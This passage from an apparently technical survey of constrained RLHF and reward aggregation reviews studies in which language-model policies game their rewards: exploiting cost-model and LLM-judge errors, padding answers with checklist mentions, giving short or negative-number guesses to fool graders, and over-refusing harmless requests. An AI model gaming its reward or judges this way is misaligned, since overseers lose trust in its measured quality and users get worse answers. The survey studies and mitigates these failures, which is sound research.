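The two answers now have costs of 0 and 2, and their average of 1 violates the limit. The first answer no longer offsets the second, and making the first look even safer brings no benefit. The average of $C^{+}$ can be zero only if (almost) every answer satisfies $C \le 0$, so the limit is now a condition on individual answers.

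The usual theory of Lagrange multipliers fits this version poorly because it typically assumes that some policy can get strictly below the limit. Here the limit is zero and $C^{+}$ is never negative, so no policy can. Peng and colleagues therefore use a penalty weight $\lambda$ that rises with each violation and never falls, up to a fixed maximum. In the update, answers that pass count only for their helpfulness. For an unsafe answer, the objective is the reward term minus $\lambda$ times the cost term, all divided by $1 + \lambda$. At $\lambda = 9$, an unsafe answer's helpfulness has a tenth of its normal weight, which is close to a veto, although the size of the violation still matters.

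One experiment started from a policy that met the average limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit made the policy no safer, while training with the rectified cost reduced the number of unsafe answers. The experiment used the cost model to count unsafe answers, so it confirms the mechanism but does not measure true harm.

The main comparison included a separate check by GPT-4. SACPO, shown in the table, trains on preference pairs for safety and helpfulness in turn, without reinforcement learning.

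| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified cost | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
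| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Rectified cost | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

The Llama policy trained with Safe RLHF showed compensation in practice. Its average cost was well below zero, yet the cost model itself classified 23% of its answers as unsafe. The rectified version reduced that to 9%, and GPT-4 also rated it much safer. Its helpfulness score rose slightly, while Safe RLHF's fell.

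The Llama rows are the fairer comparison, because the Alpaca baselines were models that other teams had already released. Even there, the rectified cost isn't the only difference between the two methods, because only one lets its multiplier fall. Some of the gain in safety may come from a heavier penalty.

The last two columns also suggest that the cost model misjudges harm. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model ranked Safe RLHF well above SACPO, but GPT-4 ranked it below. The gap between the cost model's and GPT-4's safety rates was about 20 points before training, but 39 points for Safe RLHF and 24 for the rectified method. A policy that had learned to exploit the cost model's errors would produce this pattern. So could a difference in prompts, because GPT-4 mostly graded answers to prompts from other datasets, which may have been less similar to the policies' training data. GPT-4 is also an imperfect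 judge, although none of these policies were trained against it.

Dai and colleagues had reported signs of the same weakness. On held-out data, their cost models correctly classified 96% of answers as safe or harmful in the first round, but only about 85% in the two later rounds. With the rectified cost, errors near zero matter most, because a harmful answer mistakenly given a cost of −0.1 receives full credit for helpfulness. The search for cheap water pipes similarly exploited errors at the edge of a learned constraint.

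### Guarantees about the measured cost

Alternating updates give no assurance that the final policy meets even the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* criticises Safe RLHF on this point, because that method has no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy the constraint. A high-confidence constraint adds one:

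$$\Pr\big[\,\mathbb{E}[C] \le d\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The probability is over the random draw of the data used to train and test the policy. The expectation inside it is still an average over outputs, so a guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$ does not mean that 95% of answers are safe.

A developer could test the finished policy on fresh answers, much as Thind and colleagues certified their margins. If the cost is pass/fail and the limit is a 5% failure rate, a policy that exceeds the limit has less than a 5% chance of failing on 38 or fewer of 1,000 answers. A policy with a 4.5% failure rate would also usually fail on more than 38, so the developer has to train for a rate well below the limit to pass the test. As with the earlier guarantees, the result applies to true harm only if the test uses trusted labels.

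*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does without fitted reward and cost models and estimates the updates directly from human preferences. It proves that its two algorithms converge to the global optimum of the constrained problem. The number of human queries they need grows only polynomially, but people must keep answering questions throughout training. The policy has no frozen cost model to exploit, though it could still exploit mistakes that people make consistently.

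Such methods learn by running slightly altered copies of the policy and collecting feedback on how they behave. These copies may violate a constraint even if the final policy does not. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training, including the altered copies, to satisfy all the harmlessness constraints, and proves that this holds with high probability. The constraints still apply to each policy as a whole rather than to each answer.

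### Stopping at the level where a reward is still useful

A constraint can also cap a reward score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) look for the level beyond which raising a reward lowers true quality. They call this level the proxy point and train the policy to reach but not exceed it.

The policy was GPT-2, an early language model, which learned to write the next line of a dialogue. It was trained with two rewards, neither of which came from an LLM judge. METEOR measured how closely the line's wording matched a human reference, and a classifier checked whether the line had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information.

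The best version kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each reward $R_i$ at its target $\theta_i$:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_i] = \theta_i \ \text{for each } i$$

Because these constraints are equalities, the multipliers can be negative. While a reward is below its target, its multiplier rises, so increasing that reward adds more to the policy's total reward. If the reward stays above its target, the multiplier eventually turns negative and further increases lower the total, which doesn't happen with a normal scalar reward.

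Over five runs, this version achieved higher average quality than ordinary training with fixed weights, and it was more stable when the researchers trained three times as long. Moving the targets 10% up or down made the results worse. The researchers also tried maximising the rewards subject to an upper limit on each, which is closer to the usual idea of a cap. This worked less well, probably because the multipliers swung back and forth, as in the fever example. The theory guarantees only that the average over training converges, so the policy itself can keep changing even when the average looks steady.

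The targets also applied to averages. The intent reward was 1 or 0 for each line, and its target was 0.48, so the policy was supposed to match the reference's intent on about half the lines. A gate can't set a target like this, because it would either require a match on every line or ignore the match.

The researchers measured true quality by averaging six automatic measures of word overlap and diversity. They chose these measures, which were separate from the two rewards, because the average fell when they pushed either reward too far. They then used the same average both to set the targets and to compare the methods. The experiment shows that constraints can keep a policy near a known turning point, but not that human readers would have preferred the results.

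Finding the turning point required several preliminary runs and repeated measurements of true quality. A later version searched for the targets during a single run but still needed those measurements. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a language-model reward model and used a stronger "gold" model to find its proxy point. A developer who has no trusted measure of quality besides the judge cannot tell where to stop.

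### Judges that reject single outputs

Xu and colleagues' method has no multiplier. For each task, the developers choose scripts or LLM judges that check for known weaknesses in the reward models, such as giving a high score to a wrong answer in mathematics or to a refusal of a harmless request.

In each training step, the policy writes several answers per prompt. Answers that fail any judge's check go into a negative group, and the rest go into a positive group. Two of the three optimizers make positive answers with high rewards more likely and negative answers with low rewards less likely. The third learns only from the positive group. A high reward cannot make up for a failed check, because the answer stays in the negative group. But an answer that wrongly passes every judge is compared with other positive answers by reward alone, and the flaw the judges missed may also have led the reward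 model to overrate it.

The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five kinds of task (chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, engagement, and safety) and compared the new method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The new method scored 12.5% higher on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, 5% higher on the coding benchmark HumanEval, and 2% higher on two mathematics benchmarks. Under PPO, performance on two coding benchmarks dropped sharply after a certain number of steps, but it kept improving under the new method.

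The coding results are the strongest evidence of real improvement, because those benchmarks run the generated programs against tests and don't use the reward model or the judges. They are weaker evidence that LLM judges work as gates, because scripted checks alone could have prevented the collapse. The chat benchmarks use a language model to compare answers, so a policy could score higher by matching that model's preferences without being more useful to people.

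The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the veto either, because the new method also handled each task separately, with its own reward model, judges and training settings, to avoid adding conflicting goals into one sum. An experiment on the veto alone would need to hold all of this fixed and change only what happens to an answer after a judge rejects it.

### One signal as a penalty and as a limit

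Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *IR3*. They subtracted a learned signal of reward hacking from the reward in one run and limited the same signal's average in another. The signal played a role similar to that of an LLM judge, though it was not one.

To build it, they started with a language model that had already learned to exploit its reward and an earlier version that had not. A new reward model learned to tell their answers apart, which gave an approximate account of what the training had rewarded. They then split this reward into many small features and looked for those that contributed unusually much to 100 to 500 known examples of hacking. On length bias, for instance, these features responded to restatement, padding and unnecessary caveats. The reward thus divided into a clean part and a hacking part:

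$$\hat R = \hat R_{\text{clean}} + \hat R_{\text{hack}}$$

The penalty run trained the policy on $\hat R_{\text{clean}} - \eta\,\hat R_{\text{hack}}$ with a fixed weight $\eta$. The constrained run solved

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[\hat R_{\text{clean}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\hat R_{\text{hack}}] \le \epsilon$$

with a moving multiplier, and typically set $\epsilon$ at 10 to 20% of the original level of hacking. A third run simply dropped the hacking part from the reward. The tests covered three kinds of exploitation: a synthetic case with a known true reward, excessive length, and refusal of harmless requests.

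| Measure | Original reward | Hacking part dropped | Fixed penalty | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3.52 | 4.21 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Training reward minus true reward | 1.86 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Answers both longer and worse than an alternative | 42% | 21% | 16% | 15% |
| Win rate against answers of equal length | 50.0% | 63.5% | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 10.8% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
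| Proper refusals of harmful requests | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

The penalty did slightly better on four measures, and the limit did slightly better on the two length measures. They differed by at most 1.3 percentage points on the percentage measures and 0.04 on the reward scales. The results have no error bars, so there is no basis for ranking the two. Both did better than only dropping the hacking part, though that change alone brought most of the improvement.

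The Lagrangian predicts a near tie. At any moment, the constrained run trains on $\hat R_{\text{clean}} - \lambda\,\hat R_{\text{hack}}$, so if $\lambda$ settles close to the fixed penalty weight $\eta$, the two runs have almost the same objective. The limit applies to the average, so single answers may exceed it, although Beigi and colleagues call it a hard constraint. The comparison is therefore between a fixed penalty and an adjustable one, and the limit's practical advantage is that nobody has to choose $\eta$ by hand.

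The outcome measures were separate from the hacking signal, which makes the overall improvement more credible. In the synthetic case, the true reward rose while its gap to the training reward shrank, the opposite of what exploitation would produce. However, the researchers chose the features using examples of the same kinds of hacking they later tested. They showed that the signal could recognise hacked answers before the new training but did not report how well it did so afterwards. A new exploit outside the three tests could have gone unnoticed.

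A fourth method in the same paper applied a limit to individual answers. The hacked model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers selected the one with the highest penalised reward. They kept it only if its hacking score was below a threshold, then trained the model to imitate the answers they had kept. This method did worse than both the penalty and the average limit on five of the six measures, but it had the highest win rate at equal length, 71.8%. It also replaced reinforcement learning with imitation, so the limit on individual answers may not explain either result.

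## The same verdicts, added up or required together

A rubric gives a judge many criteria to check in one answer, and training has to turn the verdicts into a single reward. This is usually done with a weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. Several experiments keep the criteria fixed and change only how the verdicts are combined, so they isolate the effect of gating better than Xu and colleagues' comparison, which changed several things at once.

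### What meeting one criterion is worth

As before, $q_i$ is 1 if an answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. Let $w_i$ be the criterion's weight. (If the criterion describes something to avoid, $q_i$ is 1 when the answer avoids it.) With positive weights, the sum is

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,q_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The grouping method of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, makes each of its $K$ groups $I_k$ a separate gate:

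$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} w_i$$

Take an answer that fails criterion $i$ and change it so that it passes, leaving everything else alone. Under the sum, the reward rises by $w_i/W$, where $W$ is the total weight, whatever else the answer contains. Under grouping, it rises by $W_k/W$ if the answer already meets every other criterion in the group, and otherwise it does not rise at all. On average, the gain is therefore $W_k/W$ times the probability that the rest of the group holds. If the criteria hold independently with probabilities $p_i$, this is the derivative of the expected reward:

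$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{group}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{W} \prod_{j \in I_k,\ j \ne i} p_j$$

Suppose a rubric for the baby with a fever has three criteria of equal weight, all in one group. The table shows how often the policy meets each criterion and how much the expected reward rises if the policy meets that criterion 10 percentage points more often.

| Criterion | How often met | Gain under the sum | Gain under grouping |
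|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | 30% | 0.033 | 0.054 |
| Explains the dose of medicine | 60% | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| Mentions fluids | 90% | 0.033 | 0.018 |

The sum rewards all three improvements equally, so it gives the policy no incentive to make the hardest one. Grouping rewards progress on the weakest criterion most. The expected reward starts at 0.60 under the sum and 0.16 under grouping. If the policy drops the advice on urgent care and always covers the other two points, its reward rises to 0.67 under the sum but falls to zero under grouping.

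Grouping, like any gate, also makes the learning signal sparser. If the policy gave the urgent-care advice in only 3% of its answers, about 88% of sets of eight answers would contain none that met all three criteria.

### Medical advice

The researchers tested this by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts with roughly 30 criteria each. They trained three policies per reward for 300 steps and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not supply the training reward, judged both.

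| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. In the full ProRubric method, a language model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a condition for failure. For example, one prompt comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four groups, and an answer fails the group on recognising an emergency if it treats the situation as non-urgent. Removing most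 of these failure conditions lowered appropriateness by about 2 points.

These results do not show that a binary gate is better than a score, and the researchers do not claim that hard conjunction is the better rule. Partial credit, which rates each group on a four-level scale, did about as well as pass/fail. So did a holistic score, where the judge reads the whole list and rates the answer from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and it is an ordinary scalar reward with no pass mark. None of the successful variants scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

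ProRubric with a single group, the variant closest to a gate on the whole answer, had the lowest coverage of the ProRubric variants. About two thirds of its sets of eight answers received identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them. The pattern was similar for an 8-billion-parameter model, whose appropriateness was 29.5 under the sum, 45.8 under ProRubric and 47.6 under the holistic score.

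All of these variants still scored below the untrained model on appropriateness at both model sizes. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so extra material can earn reward. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 11,700 under the sum and 3,000 before training. Two judges that compared whole answers without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric had helped. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of the pairs in which it had a consistent preference, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%. Both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum.

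### What the reward stopped paying for

Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording removed this gain. A paraphrase changed either reward by about one point, so the difference is well above the noise.

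Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points under the sum and 0.8 under word-for-word grouping. The second figure is surprising because grouping is supposed to penalize a critical omission heavily. This may be because, under the formula, a group that already fails for another reason loses no more points for a further omission. Grouping therefore seems to have helped mainly by no longer rewarding isolated mentions, at least at the start of training.

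Grouping also changed the judge's task. The judge returned one verdict on each group, rather than separate verdicts for a program to multiply. The improvement may therefore come partly from asking the judge to consider several requirements together. The success of the holistic score fits this explanation.

The researchers also tested whether something other than the sum had caused the loss:

- **Length.** Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness under the sum rose only to 27.1.
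- **Weights.** Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from formatting and duplicates left appropriateness at 25.3.
- **KL penalty.** A strong penalty ($\beta = 0.04$) restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage fell to 28.4 because the policy had barely moved from the untrained model.
- **Data.** Fine-tuning on example answers from the same collection of rubric data, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3.

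With a weaker KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), ProRubric reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the sum reached only 27.9 and 27.7. This ProRubric run had the best balance of the two scores in the penalty experiments, although it gave up some of ProRubric's coverage.

### Weaker evidence outside medicine

To compare domains, the researchers scored answers on four general criteria, such as whether the answer addresses the main request first and avoids repetition. Training on the sum lowered this score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing, so compensation is evidently not always harmful. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of research literature, training on the sum also did slightly better than ProRubric.

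In science, changing the aggregation alone had little effect. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, scoring the list as a whole, and rewriting the criteria one by one each gained at most 3.2 points over summing the verdicts. ProRubric, which both rewrites and groups the criteria, gained 7.5 points. The science criteria often require a specific derivation, so just naming an item rarely earns credit. In 195 of 300 edited science answers, naming an item left the reward unchanged.

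It is also unclear whether training on the sum made science answers worse overall. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 90% of the pairs it decided. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges apparently weighted those qualities differently.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

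Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already reported that training on a rubric could make answers score higher while other judges rated them worse. They proposed that this may happen because the training judge credits answers for criteria they don't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using a weighted sum of a judge's verdicts on each criterion as the reward. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. The errors in the reward were the judges' own, whereas Wang and colleagues had planted known biases in theirs. A panel of three stronger models checked the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by importance,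 that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

The training reward did not show this. With GPT-4o-mini, it was still at or near its peak when training ended, long after the panel's score had stopped improving. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. The panel's score usually peaked within about 100 steps of the point where this likelihood, relative to the likelihood with the rubric, stopped rising.

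About a third of the false credits came from criteria with several parts, where the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. This mistake is a particular risk when criteria are required together and the judge gives a single verdict on the whole group. Checking the parts separately and multiplying the verdicts would avoid it, but then one false rejection would cancel the credit for the group.

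A better judge did not solve the second problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight was on criteria that rewarded the presence of something in the answer, and less than 9% was on criteria that checked whether claims were true or unwanted material was absent. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, while its success on the truth and absence criteria fell slightly. This evidence is correlational and comes from one run per setting. All the runs also used a weighted sum, so they cannot show whether the rubric lacked a criterion or combined its existing criteria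 badly.

ProRubric's experiments can partly separate the two explanations. Regrouping the same criteria recovered some of the loss, so missing criteria cannot be the whole explanation in medicine. But another ProRubric experiment supports Mahmoud and colleagues. The researchers kept the sum and added to every rubric a criterion requiring the answer to stay within the question and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as with word-for-word grouping. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1.

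The new criterion overlaps with much of what the physicians' criteria check, so we would expect some improvement. But it gained 8 points alone, ProRubric gained 11, and the two together gained 17. That is close to the sum of their separate gains, which is consistent with the two mostly fixing different faults.

Judge errors probably contributed as well. After training on the sum, appropriateness fell by only 8 points according to a judge from the same family as the training judge, compared with 28 according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected, the same-family judge accepted 27.5% before training and about 45% after training on the sum. This increase is consistent with the policy having learned to exploit that family's weaknesses.

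### Credit that depends on a prerequisite

Some criteria make sense only if another one is met. For example, an answer that cites evidence skilfully but gets the facts wrong doesn't deserve credit for using evidence. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term false credit propagation for rewards or penalties that count even though the condition they depend on is not met.

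Their method has a language model draw a graph of these dependencies for each rubric before training. The judge still gives each criterion a separate score $p_i$ between 0 and 1. The method then reduces the score if a prerequisite is doubtful:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

$\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of prerequisites of criterion $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the credit that survives if prerequisite $j$ fails. The default is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a criterion that applies only under a certain condition. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores. Suppose the use of evidence depends strongly on correct facts, and the judge gives the evidence 0.9 and the facts 0.5. The adjusted score for evidence is $0.9 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.54$. An ordinary sum would count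 0.9, while a hard gate would count 0.9 if the score for facts met the threshold and 0 if it didn't.

This is a cleaner test of aggregation than ProRubric's, because the judge answers the same questions under every rule. Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, three times under each rule, and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Policy | Sum | Hard gate | Soft reduction |
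|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than the sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that it discards valid credit when the judge makes mistakes. In 300 human-labelled cases, the hard gate kept 23% of the credit deserved by criteria whose prerequisites held, while the soft reduction kept 65%. The soft reduction let through slightly more undeserved credit than the hard gate, but far less than the sum.

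The benchmark scores measure how well answers satisfy a rubric, so they could miss the kind of damage that ProRubric's physician criteria revealed. But in a blind comparison, people preferred the soft method's answers to the sum's in 73% of the pairs where they picked a winner. There was no such comparison for the hard gate.

Rewording the criteria achieved part of the same improvement without changing the aggregation rule. When the researchers wrote each prerequisite into the text of the dependent criterion and used an ordinary sum, the average over both policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the soft method.

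### When all-or-nothing training wins

Rewarding a response only if it met every criterion worked better than rewarding the fraction it met in *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions with many parts. A typical request might ask for five to eight hikes, sorted by duration, with headings in a certain format. The same trained judge checked every criterion under both schemes. The stricter scheme gave the policy 1 for meeting all of them and 0 otherwise.

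The untrained model satisfied every criterion in 51.4% of the benchmark's tasks on average. Training on the fraction of criteria satisfied raised this to 53.6%, and all-or-nothing training raised it to 58.1%. (A half-and-half mixture of the two has a reported average of 55.7%, but its three category scores average 52.8%.) The benchmark counts only complete success, which favours all-or-nothing training. In conversations where earlier instructions still applied, however, training on the fraction did better, with 64.4% against 56.4%.

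That measure suits the task, since a user who sets seven conditions usually wants all seven met. Requiring all the criteria together is most useful when the task needs every one of them and the policy meets them all often enough to learn.

### Why the sum itself can mislead

A small difference between aggregation formulas on existing answers can become a large one in training, because the policy learns to write more of whatever the formula scores too highly. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared formulas without training. It kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and used different formulas to choose the better of two existing answers. A flat sum and a sum over a tree of criteria differed by less than 2 percentage points in accuracy with either of two judges. Neither formula required several criteria to be met at once, so the comparison did not test gating.

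When a judge gives graded scores, equal weights do not give criteria equal influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that truly meet the criterion, minus its average score for answers that do not. If one criterion has a gain of 0.9 and another has a gain of 0.3, the first counts three times as much in an equally weighted sum.

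Correcting this imbalance made the rankings worse, even when the correction used the true labels. With Mistral-7B as the judge on one dataset, summing the raw scores put 75% of answer sets in exactly the right order, compared with 70% for the corrected scores. One reason is that stretching a weak criterion's scores also magnifies the judge's errors on it. Turning each score into a pass or fail before summing was far worse, at 31%, partly because it produced many ties. Binary verdicts therefore lose information even when no policy is being optimized against them.

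Fan and colleagues instead limit how far any one criterion can separate two answers. This gave the best result of the methods they compared as training rewards for writing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also keeps the sum but leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template earns reward less reliably. With equal weights, each criterion adds the same amount on average regardless of the rest of the answer, so a policy can still make up for a missing recommendation with easier material.

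## Gates and vetoes inside the training reward

A reward can also make credit for one signal depend on another, and the result depends heavily on whether the gate is a trusted check or a learned model.

### A trusted check in front of a weaker reward

Li and colleagues, in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, combine a primary reward $R_P$, which is 1 if the answer passes a trusted check of correctness, with an auxiliary reward $R_A$, which is 1 if the answer has some other property, such as being brief. Their method, trust-anchored gating, pays

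$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus and is 1 in the main experiments.

A small model of training explains why a sum of the two rewards can fail. Suppose that the policy can either take a shortcut or make an honest attempt. The shortcut is always brief and is correct with probability $\eta$. The honest attempt is both correct and brief with the same probability $\eta$. Otherwise it is long, and correct with probability $\rho$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the honest attempt is correct 91% of the time and the shortcut 10%. The average of the two rewards is still higher for the shortcut, at 0.55 against 0.505, because brevity is certain and correctness is not. The difference is

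$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

which is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1. Under the gate with $\lambda = 1$, the shortcut earns 0.10 and the honest attempt 0.505.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO drives the policy entirely to the shortcut under the average, even if the policy starts out mostly honest. Under the gate, GRPO drives it entirely to the honest attempt if $\rho$ is above zero. The proof uses the expected update and ignores sampling randomness.

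GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which undoes much of the effect of simply giving brevity a small weight instead of gating it. Suppose brevity is worth only 0.1, and a group of eight answers has two brief ones and none that are correct. The brief answers get advantages of about +1.73 and the others −0.58, exactly as if brevity were worth 1. Hard prompts produce many such groups. Under the gate, all eight answers get zero reward and the policy doesn't change. Groups with identical rewards are usually a drawback of gating, but here they prevent training from reinforcing brief, incorrect answers.

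The mathematics experiments used two auxiliary rewards, one for answers of fewer than 200 tokens and one for answers with a negative final number. The second imitates a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution. The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems for which at least one of four answers was correct.

| Reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
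|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Qwen3) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Both properties required | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Gate on correctness | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

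With the brevity reward, the 4B model's answers were 44% shorter under the gate than after training on correctness alone. The equal sum shrank them to about nine tokens, leaving only a guess. Results were similar in programming, where the added reward was a bonus for fast programs. The 4B model's pass@4 was 0.595 under the gate and 0.350 under the sum, and the gated model's programs ran slightly faster than those of a model trained only on correctness.

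The gate did not remove every side effect of the bonus. In the smaller model, the share of short answers rose from 2% to 55%, and 39% of all answers ended up short and wrong. Those answers get no reward, but the policy presumably can't predict which short answers will be right. On two Llama models, where the bonus went to answers under 128 tokens, accuracy was 0.77 when only correctness was rewarded and 0.66 and 0.63 with the gated bonus. Several ungated rewards kept accuracy at 0.55 or higher, so the gate's advantage was much smaller there.

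The method also chooses which reward should serve as the gate by briefly training a policy on each reward alone and picking the one that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. It picked correctness in every setting, and the auxiliary rewards moved the Qwen policies 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did. The test assumes that shortcuts look unlike anything the original model writes. An exploitable LLM judge might pass the test, because Wang's policies fooled their judges with ordinary, fluent solutions.

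### When the gate demands the flaw

Requiring both correctness and the auxiliary property is stricter than gating a bonus, and it worked much worse. The reward is $\min(R_P, R_A)$, which is zero if either property is missing. With the flawed grader, it left the 4B model at 0.051, below the untrained model, and 76% of the answers were negative. Only the 5% of problems with a negative solution can produce any reward, so all the learning comes from problems where every rewarded answer is negative. In the same setting, the sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 kept the 4B model at 0.616, although the minimum did better than the sum for the smaller model.

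The gate caused this collapse by rejecting most of the correct answers. Every answer it rewarded was correct, so false positives were not the cause. In the brevity setting, both checks were also accurate, but a lucky guess earned the full reward and a careful long solution earned none. An LLM judge with perfect precision could have the same effect if it systematically rejected a common kind of good answer, such as answers that admit uncertainty.

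The Lagrange multiplier's failure is easy to misread, because this baseline put its limit on the auxiliary property and not on correctness. The policy had to earn $R_A$ on at least half of its answers while maximising correctness:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R_P] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_A] \ge 0.5$$

With the flawed grader, half of the answers had to be negative, when about one in twenty should have been. Once the policy exceeded the limit, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The 4B policy never recovered, and 92% of its final answers were negative. It had probably stopped writing the worked solutions that the correctness reward could have reinforced. This result is not evidence against limiting harm, as Safe RLHF does, or against maximising brevity while keeping correctness above a minimum.

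### Adding or multiplying a learned signal

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, compared a sum and a product of the same two signals. Their method, VARL, trains a second model called a discriminator alongside the policy. The discriminator learns to tell the policy's outputs from demonstrations, which people wrote in most of the experiments. The reward is

$$R = C \cdot D$$

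where $C$ is 1 if the output passes the task's check and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration. The alternative was $C + D$.

In one task, the policy repaired faulty Python programs, and unit tests supplied $C$. A policy rewarded only for passing the tests rewrote programs from scratch. With the product as the reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% while the edits stayed about as small as human ones. Using the sum as the reward worked about as well.

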